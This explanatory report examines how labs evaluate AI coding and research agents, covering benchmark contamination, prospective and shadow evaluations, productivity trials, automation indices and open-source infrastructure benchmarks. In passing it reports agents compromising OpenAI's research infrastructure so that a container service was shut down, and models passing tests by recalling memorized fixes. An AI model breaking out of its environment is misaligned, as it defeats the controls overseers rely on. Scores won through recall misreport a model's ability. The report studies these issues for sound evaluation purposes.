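Meta has started recording its employees' work to train agents that can do work tasks by themselves. Paul and Horwitz (2026) report for Reuters that software on US employees' computers captures keystrokes, clicks, mouse movements and occasional images of the screen. If an engineer fixes a bug on one of these computers, the fix may enter the training data even if it is never merged.

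OpenAI has disclosed much less. The *OpenAI Transparency Report*, by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, quotes OpenAI's statement that the training data for o3 and o4-mini included information that "users or human trainers and researchers provide or generate". That could include OpenAI's internal code, or only examples that people wrote for training. The report gave OpenAI no credit for disclosing the main sources of its usage data or human-made data, how much of the data was code, or whether outsiders could inspect it.

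When labs publish a model's score on their own past work, none appears to say whether the model trained on the repositories the test items came from. Labs also don't usually say whether they train on staff sessions or on tasks built from their own merged changes. Readers therefore can't tell how much of OpenAI's 59.33% on the pull-request test reflects recall, if any.

### How researchers showed that models had seen SWE-bench

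The clearest evidence of contamination comes from public code, which outsiders can inspect. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company considered almost impossible, worth about 6 points on the 500-task test. One of them, from the web framework Django, had tests that required a new parameter, `edit_only`, which the prompt didn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the point that this parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2. The task used code from just before that release, so an engineer working on it at the time could not have known this.

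OpenAI then looked for contamination in models from three companies. It gave GPT-5 each task's description, reference solution and tests, and had it question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for up to 15 turns, changing its approach as it went. A judge model labelled how much task-specific information each answer revealed. Because GPT-5 knew the solutions and might have revealed them to the other models, a second judge checked for this in the strongest cases, and people reviewed the examples OpenAI published.

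GPT-5.2 wrote the exact condition that the fix had added when given part of one task's description. Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the changed code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the corrected rule for valid usernames and the line numbers of the change when given only a task's identifier. OpenAI concluded that all the models had seen at least some of the problems and solutions in training, but it didn't publish how many.

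*Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much four other models were exposed to SWE-bench Verified. Human experts revealed each task piece by piece, without the code, and noted when a model produced details it hadn't been given. Every model showed signs of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks and recalled parts of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%. The 18% is better evidence of recall, because the 65% seems to include cases where a model named the right file or function, which a model that knows Django well might do from the description alone.

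Chen and colleagues also measured how much exposure helps. They gave the agents a disguised version of each codebase, with new names for its files and functions. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`. They also reworded the descriptions, reordered functions within files and rewrote code near the fix without changing what it did. A translation system restored the original names in the agents' commands, and the researchers graded the results with the same tests.

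GPT-5.1's score fell from 44.6% to 36.2%, GPT-5.4-mini's from 46.8% to 35.6%, and DeepSeek-v4-Flash's from 72.8% to 66.8%. Renaming alone accounted for most of the drop, and rewording the descriptions made little or no difference. The agents spent over 80% of their extra steps finding their way around the code. In one case, an agent took 217 steps instead of 37 and produced the same patch.

These losses mix recall with familiarity, because the new names hide cues that might trigger a remembered fix and also make ordinary knowledge of Django harder to use. Even an experienced Django developer would slow down after such a renaming. If a lab wants to know how useful the model is to its own staff, it shouldn't deduct the whole loss from the model's score.

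To check that the disguise hadn't simply made the work harder, Chen and colleagues tried it on 110 tasks created after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 19 of them (17.27%) with or without the disguise. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because losing the same share of its successes as on SWE-bench Verified would have meant only four or five fewer solved tasks, a drop that chance could hide.

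Evaluators can also look for copied code in the solutions themselves. *E2E-SWE* (2026), a test in which agents build whole programs from a specification, compares their code with the public original by counting runs of 12 tokens, the small units into which software splits text:

containment = (runs in the agent's code that also occur in the original) / (all runs in the agent's code)

Claude Fable 5 exceeded 50% on 30 tasks and reached 98% on one. Claude Opus 5 exceeded 50% on 25 tasks, the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 on two, and the eight other models on none. Models can therefore differ a lot in how much they reproduce, and a comparison on public code may favour the ones that reproduce most.

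Low overlap doesn't rule out help from memorized code, though. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found little similarity between agents' passing solutions and the merged changes, at most 0.16 for Opus 4.7 and 0.14 for GPT-5.4. That makes word-for-word copying unlikely, but a model that remembered only the name `edit_only` could pass a test because of that name and still show little overlap.

Earlier researchers considered the problem small. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites SWE-bench's creators, who claimed that a task's difficulty doesn't depend on when developers resolved the issue. They made that claim when they created the benchmark, before any model could have trained on the benchmark itself, so the evidence from 2026 should count for more.

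### Public and private code in SWE-Bench Pro

If models benefit from having seen public code, they should do worse on private code. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) draws its public tasks from 11 open-source projects and another 276 tasks from 18 private codebases, which its maker, the data company Scale AI, bought from startups. The models in the table worked on the public tasks with a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task. The private runs seem to have had similar limits, since Scale AI's announcement, *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), also compares Opus 4.1's 17.8% on the private tasks with its 22.7% on the public ones.

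| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.6% | 9.1% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 13.5% | 10.1% | 3.4 |
| GPT-4o | 4.9% | 3.6% | 1.3 |

The gap is real, but some published comparisons exaggerate it. Morph's *SWE-bench Pro*, a page by a company that sells coding tools, lists the 9.1% beside the 42.7% that Sonnet 4 scored on the public tasks in runs with looser limits. Most of that 34-point gap comes from the difference in limits.

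Contamination may not explain even the smaller gap. Startup code may have fewer tests and less documentation than popular open-source projects. Deng and colleagues found that all models solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in some public projects, while some models solved more than half in others. With so few projects on each side, a gap of five or ten points could depend on which ones Scale AI happened to choose.

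Comparing how far each model's score drops helps a little, because every model faces the same two sets of projects. Morph also reproduces Scale AI's private results for newer models, and four of these models used the same agent program on both sets. GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 points lower on the private set, Meta's Muse Spark models about 10 points lower, and Opus 4.6 only 4.8 points lower. Harder private projects would explain why every model dropped, but not why GPT-5.4 dropped about 11 points more than Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 may have gained more from code it saw in training, or it may be weaker at the kind of work that startups do. The difference is also only slightly larger than chance could produce.

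Deng and colleagues hoped to keep even the public tasks out of training data by choosing projects under copyleft licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. They expected AI companies to avoid such code for legal reasons. OpenAI still found some contamination in these tasks, though it was rarer and milder than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix. Scale AI keeps another 858 tasks secret, but these also come from public projects, so the answers are still online.

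Private startup code avoids this problem because no AI lab owns it. A lab's own code is also private, but the lab running the test is the one company that can easily train on it.

### Keeping the answers out of training

The simplest remedy is a date cutoff, which means testing the model only on work finished after the newest material in its training data. The cutoff has to account for every stage of training. If the pretraining data ends in January but the lab trained on staff sessions until June, a ticket from March may be contaminated even though it postdates the official cutoff.

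A lab can also exclude whole repositories from training. This protects both old and new test items, but it leaves the model less familiar with that code and therefore less useful. A compromise is to train only on code from before the earliest test item and to exclude everything written about the items since. The lab could exclude these records for a random half of the items and include them for the other half. If the model did much better on the half it had seen, recall would be the likely reason, because the two halves would otherwise differ only by chance.

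Marker strings, often called canary strings, are unique sequences of characters that evaluators put into test files so that whoever prepares the training data can discard every document containing one. OpenAI recommends strict use of these markers, along with password protection for published test sets. But a marker only protects the copy it is in. If an engineer pastes the text of a ticket into a chat, that copy won't include the marker, and neither will the fix merged into the main codebase.

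*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) uses 100 tasks written by experts, keeps 76 of them private, and checks for similarity to 93 public benchmark datasets. Tasks written for a benchmark are less suitable here because the point is to test agents on work that a lab has really done. Tasks taken from work finished after a model's training keep that realism, but they stop being fresh once the next model trains on them.

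If a model has already seen the test items, the lab can screen them for signs of memorization. According to *SWE Atlas*, Anthropic did this for Opus 4.7 on three public benchmarks and left the suspicious problems out of its headline scores. Screening works best for word-for-word recall and can miss a remembered detail like `edit_only`.

### Checking scores around the cutoff

A lab can estimate the effect of exposure by comparing scores on items from before and after the cutoff. The later items may be harder for other reasons, so it also needs a control, a model that never trained on the lab's code. Here is an invented result:

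| Model | Items before the cutoff | Items after the cutoff | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the lab's code | 70% | 55% | 15 |
| Control | 50% | 47% | 3 |

The control's score fell from 50% on the older items to 47% on the later ones, which suggests that the later items are about 3 points harder. The lab's model fell from 70% to 55%, a drop 12 points larger than the control's. If nothing else differed, those 12 points would be the effect of exposure, and the lab's model would have scored about 58% on the older items without it.

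But a change in the kind of work could produce the same four scores without any recall. Suppose the lab's model solves 85% of bug fixes and 40% of new features, and the control solves 53% and 44%. If two-thirds of the items before the cutoff are bug fixes but only one-third of the items after it are, the scores match the table. To rule this out, evaluators should compare scores before and after the cutoff separately for bug fixes and new features.

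Outdated knowledge of the code could also explain part of the excess, if engineers reorganised the code after the cutoff. Scores by month can help distinguish this from recall of merged fixes, because recall should end abruptly at the cutoff, while outdated knowledge should lower the score gradually.

The estimate is also noisy because it combines four uncertain scores. With 60 items on each side of the cutoff, the margin of error on the excess is about 25 points, twice the excess. Distinguishing a 12-point excess from zero would take roughly 250 items on each side, or somewhat fewer because both models attempt the same items.

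The 12-point estimate of the effect of exposure can also be too low. If later stages of training exposed the model to some of the newer items, the 55% is too high and the estimate understates the effect. The estimate is also too low if the control had seen some of the older items, for instance because the lab had published part of that code.

Even if the excess is small, the lab's code may have given the model an advantage, since familiarity can raise its score on both sides of the cutoff. That advantage is fine in a claim about the lab's own work, where the lab should report the 55% because its next tickets will also be new to the model. In a comparison with another lab's model, the 55% is still too high, by an amount this check can't measure.

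## Is it better to test on past work or on incoming work?

A fix that nobody has written yet can't be in a model's training data. Evaluators who worry about contamination can therefore test the agent on new tickets as they arrive, before anyone has solved them. This is called a *prospective evaluation*. A test on finished work, such as OpenAI's pull-request test, is a *retrospective evaluation*.

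In a prospective test, the evaluators save the code and records when the learning-rate ticket arrives, give the ticket to the agent, and wait to see what the engineers do. In a retrospective test, they find the ticket months later, together with the merged fix.

### What each design gives up

| | Past work | Incoming work |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Evaluators rebuild an old environment once and reuse the item for every model | The environment already runs, but experts have to grade new items in every round |
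| Repeatability | Any number of attempts from the same starting point | The project moves on, so a second attempt needs a saved snapshot |
| Contamination | The model may have trained on the fix | No fix exists, though the agent may see the engineers' progress |
| Ground truth | The merged change, plus any later repairs | Nothing until the engineers finish, and sometimes nothing at all |
| Comparison across models | Every model attempts the same items | Each new model meets different tickets |

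Incoming work has no ground truth yet, but because it is chosen before anyone knows how it will turn out, the sample usefully includes work that engineers later abandon. Suppose 100 tickets arrive in a week. Engineers eventually merge a change for 60, close 25 as not worth doing, and never get to the other 15. A test built from merged changes could use only the 60, while a prospective test includes all 100 and can credit an agent for correctly advising against one of the 25. For the 15 unfinished tickets, the evaluators need an expert's opinion or have to count the result as unknown.

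Comparing models is harder on incoming work because the tickets change between tests. Suppose an old model solves 50% of the spring's tickets and a new one solves 60% of the autumn's. If the autumn tickets are harder, the old model might solve only 40% of them, which would make the real gain 20 points instead of 10. To find out, the lab has to run the old model on the autumn tickets too, which doubles the number of runs and requires keeping the old model available.

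An incoming item becomes past work once the engineers finish it. A lab that saves a snapshot of each sampled ticket when it arrives can reuse it later, but the result is free of contamination only for models that finished training before the fix existed. So past work is better for comparing many models cheaply, and incoming work is better for estimating what today's agent can do with today's tickets. The several ways to test on incoming work measure rather different things.

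### An agent working in parallel

The least disruptive way to test on incoming work is to let an agent attempt a ticket in a separate copy of the code while an engineer works on the same ticket as usual. She sees the agent's solution only after merging her own, so it can't influence the project or the reference solution.

The copy has to be isolated in both directions. If the agent can read the team's chat, it may see the engineer's message on Tuesday saying she has found the cause. If it can write to live systems, its experiments may interfere with real training runs. In July 2026, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, so evaluators can't assume that an ordinary container will hold a strong agent. Testing on the lab's current machines also means evaluators don't have to rebuild old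 environments, but every check on 64 GPUs uses computing time that researchers could have used.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried something close to this with whole research projects. In what they call a shadow evaluation, an agent gets the central question of an unpublished paper, works on it without seeing the paper, and writes its own paper. The original authors then grade the result as they would a conference submission. The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when a model for tables of data receives data unlike the data it was built for.

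This test used past work, since the researchers had already finished their papers, but the answers were still secret. That helped because the agent couldn't look up the findings and the graders had spent months on the same question. But the graders also knew which approach had worked for them and might prefer it, and they wrote the agent's question after they knew the answer, although they tried not to hint at promising paths. A lab could run the same test on any finished internal project whose records it had kept out of training.

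The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 to spend on the model, a budget for GPUs, its own virtual machine and open access to the web. The researchers extended the deadline from five days to six. On a scale from 1 to 6, the authors gave the personas paper a 2 (reject) and the tables paper a 1 (strong reject).

The agents did the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in the program that ran them. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, but the agents dropped them after small tests on synthetic or hand-picked data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, then wrote a paper arguing that the thing it had been asked to find did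 not exist. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

To check whether the program around the model caused the mistakes, the researchers repeated the tables question with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent. The agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days but otherwise made many of the same mistakes.

The result is clear, but only for two questions, which is a very small sample. The graders weren't blind and had coauthored the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. Stronger models have appeared since the evaluation. The team also couldn't test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research. A lab testing its own models wouldn't need to accept that limit.

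Before sharing any results, the researchers also asked twelve collaborators, who study AI research professionally, for predictions. The median respondent gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a "weak accept", so their failure was not very surprising. But most of the collaborators underestimated the agents' engineering ability. Nine of the eleven who answered another question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which did not happen.

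Agents do much better at research when they can measure their progress with a score. In an experiment that Anthropic describes, Claude agents looked for ways to have a weak model supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute, though the method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, which the agents in the shadow evaluation had to do themselves.

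How much this weakness matters to a lab depends on how much of its progress comes from open-ended questions, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most of the work consists of improving a known measure, their test covers the less important part of the job. Still, no test made of separate tickets would have revealed the weakness, because an agent could pass every ticket in a project and still give up on the right idea on the first afternoon.

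### Assigning tickets at random

A parallel attempt doesn't measure how much time an agent saves its users. To measure that, evaluators can randomly decide for each incoming ticket whether the engineer may use AI. The two groups of tickets then differ only by chance, so a large difference in working time must come from the AI.

METR did this in a trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025). Sixteen developers listed real issues from large open-source projects they had contributed to for years. For each of the 246 issues, which took about two hours each, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

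The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They were wrong about the direction of the effect, which is a good reason to distrust surveys such as Anthropic's, where the median researcher reported a fourfold gain. But the trial doesn't show that today's agents slow people down, because the models are from early 2025 and the developers knew their projects so well that an assistant had less to add.

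*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) reports on a second METR trial, which began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers, 47 new ones and more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR thinks AI probably helped developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but considers these figures very weak evidence of how much more.

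The study had a selection problem, because randomly assigning tasks to be done with or without AI makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who signed up. Between 30% and 50% of those who did take part said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

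A hypothetical example shows how large the effect can be. A developer has 80 ordinary issues that each take two hours by hand and 1.8 hours with AI, and 20 tedious ones that each take four hours by hand and one hour with AI. She keeps the tedious ones out of the trial, so it measures a saving of 10%. On all 100 issues, AI would cut her time from 240 hours to 164, a saving of 32%.

Agents that run in the background caused another problem for METR. A developer who starts an agent on one issue and works on something else while it runs can't easily say how long the first issue took.

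At a lab where AI writes most of the code, these problems would be worse. Hardly any engineer would agree to work by hand for half the week, and the lab wouldn't want to pay for it. It would be more practical to assign each ticket at random to either the old model or the new one and let the engineer work as usual. This would show how much better the new model is than the old one, but not how much either helps compared with no AI.

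Testing on incoming work also takes a lot of tickets. If each model gets 200 and they solve 60% and 50%, the margin of error on the difference is about 10 points, so the gain could be close to zero. With past work, both models can attempt the same 200 items. Suppose the new model solves 30 that the old one fails, and the old one solves 10 that the new one fails. The difference is again 10 points, but the margin of error is only about 6, with half as many items. Incoming tickets also affect one another. An engineer who has just watched the new model repair the resume code will handle the next ticket about that code faster, whichever model she gets.

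### Scoring ordinary use

The easiest way to track incoming work is to score what staff already do with agents. Nobody has to prepare test items, and the tasks are real. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish such figures, but they define success differently.

OpenAI's published success rates generally rose between January and July 2026. They exclude tasks whose outcome its AI classifier couldn't determine, but include tasks in which somebody intervened, as happened in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

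Both the omitted tasks and the interventions can greatly affect the success rate. Suppose researchers give agents 1,000 tasks of this length, and the classifier finds 420 successes, 280 failures and 300 uncertain outcomes. The published rate, excluding the uncertain outcomes, would be 60%, but the true rate could be from 42% to 72%. If people intervened in more than half of the 420 successes, the agents finished fewer than 210 tasks alone, or less than 30% of those with a known outcome.

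Anthropic has a stricter rule, counting a session with Claude Code, its coding agent, as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections. By this rule, Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, was 76%, up 50 points from six months before. The two companies' figures aren't directly comparable, since the same 1,000 tasks in the invented example would score 60% by OpenAI's rule and could score under 30% by Anthropic's, depending on how many interventions were corrections.

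The strict rule also has a weakness, because an engineer who doesn't check the result won't correct it. If she accepts a fix for the learning rate that also overwrites rates set by hand, the record will contain no correction, and the judge would have to notice the fault without one. As people review less of the code that agents write, corrections will become rarer even if the code is no better. Anthropic reports that staff correct and redirect Claude less than they did a year ago, and it treats this as evidence that the code works. It is some evidence, but a lab should also inspect a random sample of the uncorrected sessions some weeks later.

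Anthropic checked the Claude judge for its next-step test but describes no similar check of the one behind this measure. AI judges can be too lenient. In the shadow evaluation, an AI reviewer that saw only the finished papers mostly gave them a "weak reject", while the human experts rejected them outright. One outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited that review in their final reports. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell whether their stricter AI reviewers recognised bad work or rejected everything, because they had no good paper to test them on. To check an AI judge, a lab needs both sessions that experts know succeeded and sessions they know failed.

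### How much of the work AI leads

Success rates cover only the tasks that people hand over. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a prototype automation index that covers the company's research as a whole. The index uses Epoch AI's automation levels, labeled AL0 to AL5. The descriptions below follow Epoch AI, and the examples are invented.

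| Level | Role of the AI | The learning-rate ticket at this level |
|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Adds nothing | The engineer works alone |
| AL1 | Occasionally convenient, without changing how people do the work | She asks it what a function does |
| AL2, assists | Speeds up parts of the task while a person drives and reviews everything | It drafts the test, and she does the rest |
| AL3, collaborates | Does large chunks under close human direction | She finds the cause and tells it which files to change |
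| AL4, leads | Does most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises and approves | She pastes in the ticket and reviews the pull request |
| AL5, autonomous | Does the whole task with little or no human involvement | It notices the wrong rate, fixes it and merges the change |

Based on its internal records, Anthropic rated 26% of its AI R&D work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1% in February. Mint reports that no measured area had reached AL5. Anthropic seems to define AL5 a little more strictly than Epoch AI does, as finding a problem, solving it and deploying the solution with no human involvement.

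The jump from under 1% to 26% in six months may reflect a large change in the work, but a small one could also produce it, because the figure counts only work that passes one threshold. If all the work had been at AL3 in February and 26% of it had moved up one level by August, the average would have risen from 3 to 3.26. Much of the work may have been just below the threshold in February, where a modest improvement in the agent, or a slightly more generous reading of "high-level request", would move it past. The share of work at every level would be more informative, along with examples that the raters found hard to classify.

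The line between AL4 and AL5 depends on how much a person supervises, which written records don't show reliably. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. Staff can't have followed most of them step by step. An engineer who approves a pull request without reading it leaves the same record as one who spends an hour on it, so some work rated as AL4 may be closer to AL5 in practice. Anthropic's automatic monitor checks every agent's work for dangerous actions, but it doesn't check whether the research is right.

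Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Outsiders have begun to examine Anthropic's internal evidence on the pace of its research, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relied on most heavily.

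The index also reflects how a company chooses to work, not only what its models can do. Anthropic says it would expect its numbers to change if AI companies agreed to slow development. A security rule that took Claude off some projects could lower the index without making Claude less capable. OpenAI's August restrictions had a similar effect on its experiments. In the week after OpenAI confined its Astra model to more secure environments, its reinforcement learning work used 59.2% less computing power on models of that class and 17.2% more on other models.

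### When staff choose what to delegate

All these measures of ordinary use depend on which tasks people give to an agent. Suppose a lab has 1,000 tasks a month, half of them easy and half hard. In the first month, staff don't know what the agent is good at, so they delegate 200 easy tasks and 200 hard ones. By the sixth month, they know what it is good at. In the seventh, a better agent arrives, and they trust it with all 1,000 tasks.

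| Month | Easy tasks solved | Hard tasks solved | Published success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 180 of 200 (90%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 55% |
| Sixth | 360 of 400 (90%) | 10 of 50 (20%) | 82% |
| Seventh, better agent | 475 of 500 (95%) | 250 of 500 (50%) | 73% |

The rate rises by 27 points while the agent stays the same, then falls by about 10 when the agent improves. Separate figures for easy and hard tasks would show what happened, and both companies divide tasks by difficulty. This helps a good deal, but staff can still choose which tasks to delegate within a group. For example, two bugs may each take a person five hours, but the researcher may delegate only the one with a clear error message.

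Claude's success rate on open-ended tasks at Anthropic rose from 26% in November 2025 to 76% in May 2026, and much of that rise is probably real. Suppose instead that Claude had always solved 90% of the well-documented problems and 20% of the rest, and researchers had only become choosier about what they delegated. The well-documented share of delegated problems would then have had to grow from about 9% to 80% in six months. Such a large change is hard to believe, particularly since models improved on other tests over the same period. But the 76% rate is still weak evidence of how well Claude would do on the open-ended problems that Anthropic's researchers kept for themselves.

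Failures can also change what counts as a task. If an agent fails in two sessions and succeeds in a third, after the researcher makes the request clearer, the success rate is 33% by session and 100% by task. A lab that switches from one count to the other can report a large improvement without any change in the agents, so it should publish its counting rule with the success rate.

Evaluators can estimate how the agent would do on the work that staff keep for themselves by sampling it. In the sixth month of the example, staff delegated 450 tasks, of which the agent solved 370, and kept 550. The evaluators could draw 60 of those 550 at random, before anyone starts on them, and have the agent attempt each in parallel with the person doing it. If it solves 20 of the 60, it would probably have solved about 183 of the 550. Adding the 370 gives 553 out of 1,000, or 55%, with a margin of error of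 about 7 points. That is 27 points below the published rate, and it matches what the agent could do in the first month. The lab would need 60 expert judgements a month and some computing time, and staff would have to write down the tasks they meant to do themselves.

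## Can open-source AI software stand in for secret lab work?

Most outsiders cannot draw test items from a lab's tickets or code, but they can use a *public stand-in*, an open-source project whose work resembles the lab's. Anyone can inspect the items and rerun the test, but a score on public work is useful only if it predicts the score on the lab's own work.

### Projects that resemble lab infrastructure

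| Project | What it does |
|---|---|
| PyTorch | Provides the basic tools for building and training neural networks |
| JAX | Compiles numerical Python code into fast programs for GPUs and Google's own chips |
| Megatron-LM | Splits a large model and its training across many GPUs |
| DeepSpeed | Saves memory by dividing the data that training needs among the GPUs |
| verl | Trains language models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs |
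| vLLM and SGLang | Run finished models for many users at once |

According to Hugging Face's *Accelerate documentation*, DeepSpeed can divide a model's parameters, the gradients used to adjust them, and the working data of the optimizer, the algorithm that makes the adjustments.

Some of this software came from AI labs. PyTorch began at Meta and JAX at Google. OpenAI has released Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels, and DeepSeek has released DeepEP, a library for exchanging data between GPUs. But labs probably hold back the software that gives them the biggest advantage.

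### Benchmarks built from these projects

Deng, Ruan and colleagues (2026) describe the benchmark closest to a lab's training work in *InfraDev*. They built it from Megatron-LM, vLLM and verl, starting with 21,389 pull requests merged between January 2025 and September 2026. They kept changes of at least 1,000 lines that added tests and touched several files, then picked 36 by hand. The average change covers 17 files, and 20 of the 36 need more than one GPU. An agent gets two and a half hours on a machine with eight GPUs.

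The projects' own tests were weak. For 24 of the 36 changes, no test checked a numerical result. Fifteen changes were meant to save time, memory or communication, and for 13 of them no test checked the saving. The researchers therefore had an AI agent write wrong solutions that passed the original tests, and then write hidden tests to catch them. For example, one change makes verl send only the values that have changed since the last training step. A wrong solution sent 65,536 values when only 655 had changed, so the new test counts the values sent.

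Six models made one attempt at each of the 36 tasks. Of their 216 solutions, 102 passed the original tests, but only 69 also passed the new ones. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol did best, solving 14 tasks (38.9%), and the weakest model solved nine. The margin of error on the best score is about 16 percentage points, so a lead of one or two tasks is weak evidence that one model is better.

The prompts mattered even more than the tests. The researchers wrote new prompts that named every function the tests call. When they instead gave GPT-6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro the developers' original descriptions of the 19 Megatron-LM tasks, neither model solved any of the tasks.

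*SWE-Serve* (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026) contains 53 tasks built from 83 changes merged into SGLang since December 2025. These changes are smaller, with a median of 553 lines, and each task runs on one GPU or none. An agent must pass every hidden test, and in 19 tasks these include end-to-end tests that start the server with a real model and send it requests. Of the 11 models tested, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest, each averaging 75% over three attempts, and the weakest scored 35%.

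The end-to-end tests caught many faulty solutions that had passed everything else. Across the 19 tasks, 45.9% of solutions passed all the tests, and 69.4% would have passed without the end-to-end ones. Part of that rise comes from having fewer tests, so on the 12 tasks that allowed it, Williams and colleagues compared removing end-to-end tests with removing the same number of other tests. Removing the end-to-end tests let through about twice as many extra solutions.

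Two models were tested on both benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 75% of the tasks in SWE-Serve and 30.6% in InfraDev, and Kimi K3, a Chinese model, solved 64% and 30.6%. On InfraDev's ten vLLM tasks, which should be the most similar to SWE-Serve's, each of the six models tested solved just one. The benchmarks differ in the size of the changes, the strictness of the tests and the program around the model. Deng, Ruan and colleagues also saw signs that GPT-5.6 Sol may have been running below its usual quality when they tested it. Still, someone looking for a public estimate of how well GPT-5.6 Sol would do a lab's serving work could find either 10% or 75%.

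Other benchmarks focus on speed. *ISO-Bench* (2026) contains 54 tasks drawn from changes that made vLLM (39 tasks) or SGLang (15) faster. It takes the commands for measuring speed from the discussion of each pull request, so it measures speed the way the developers did.

For Xu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOLAB*, senior researchers and engineers contributed 36 problems based on ones they had faced in their own work, which is closer to nomination by a lab's staff than to a sample of pull requests. The agent starts with a correct but slow program and has between two and 12 hours to improve it. On tasks about speed, the score is

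score = ½ × log(starting time / agent's time) / log(starting time / expert's time)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. An agent that matches the expert scores 0.5. If the program took 100 seconds at first and the expert got it down to 10, an agent that reaches 20 seconds scores 0.35. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of 17 models, averaged 0.38 on the four GPU kernels, so it was usually slower than the expert. Stronger models have appeared since.

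*TensorBench* (2026) tests agents on a compiler-based framework, the same broad type of software as JAX. Scores also varied widely, with seven agents passing between 22.1% and 64.8% of the tasks.

### A public version of the learning-rate ticket

Public projects have had faults much like the one in the learning-rate ticket. *Fix(scheduler): WarmupLR inherits optimizer lr when not specified* (Vensenmu and Ruwase, 2025) describes one in DeepSpeed. During warm-up, DeepSpeed ignored the learning rate the user had given the optimizer and raised the rate to 0.001, unless the user had also entered a rate in the warm-up settings. The fix makes the warm-up use the optimizer's rate.

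The fix also had a bug. A run can use different learning rates for different groups of parameters, but the new code gave every group the first group's rate. Barkhordar and Tanaka corrected this in 2026 in *Fix WarmupLR collapsing multi-group base LRs to group 0's*. In their example, two groups that should have warmed up to 0.1 and 0.2 both warmed up to 0.1. The 2025 fix would therefore have been a faulty reference solution, and tests with only one parameter group could not have revealed the problem.

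PyTorch has had problems more like the one in the ticket, because they affect resumed runs. PyTorch's *LRScheduler* documentation warns that creating a new schedule overwrites the optimizer's learning rates. A program that loads a saved run and then creates the schedule therefore loses the rates it just restored. *Fix CosineAnnealingLR on restart* deals with another schedule, whose starting rate was inconsistent when a run resumed partway through.

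These faults aren't exact matches, because none of them depends on the number of GPUs. The public records are also far more complete than the invented ticket. Vensenmu and Ruwase explain the bug, the fix and how they verified it, because readers of a public pull request may know nothing about the case. Barkhordar and Tanaka checked their repair on a machine without a GPU, whereas the engineer in the example used 64 GPUs. An agent tested on the DeepSpeed bug would need to do a similar calculation but have much less to find out.

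### What carries over to a lab

Numerical bugs probably carry over best from open-source software to labs' private code, because the mathematics of training is much the same everywhere. Deng, Ruan and colleagues found numerical errors in 24 of the solutions they analysed. All 24 involved incorrect mathematics, not just lost precision. One solution produced a loss of 19.95 where the correct value was zero. An agent that makes this kind of mistake in Megatron-LM will probably make it in a lab's private framework too.

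Results on GPU performance work should also carry over fairly well to lab code, including the agents' weaknesses. In the traced InfraDev runs, agents wrote thousands of checks of their own code, but fewer than 2% of those checks measured memory, time or communication. Models also tended to mishandle replay, in which a GPU repeats a recorded sequence of work without rerunning the Python code around it. Their solutions worked in ordinary mode but skipped necessary steps during a replay.

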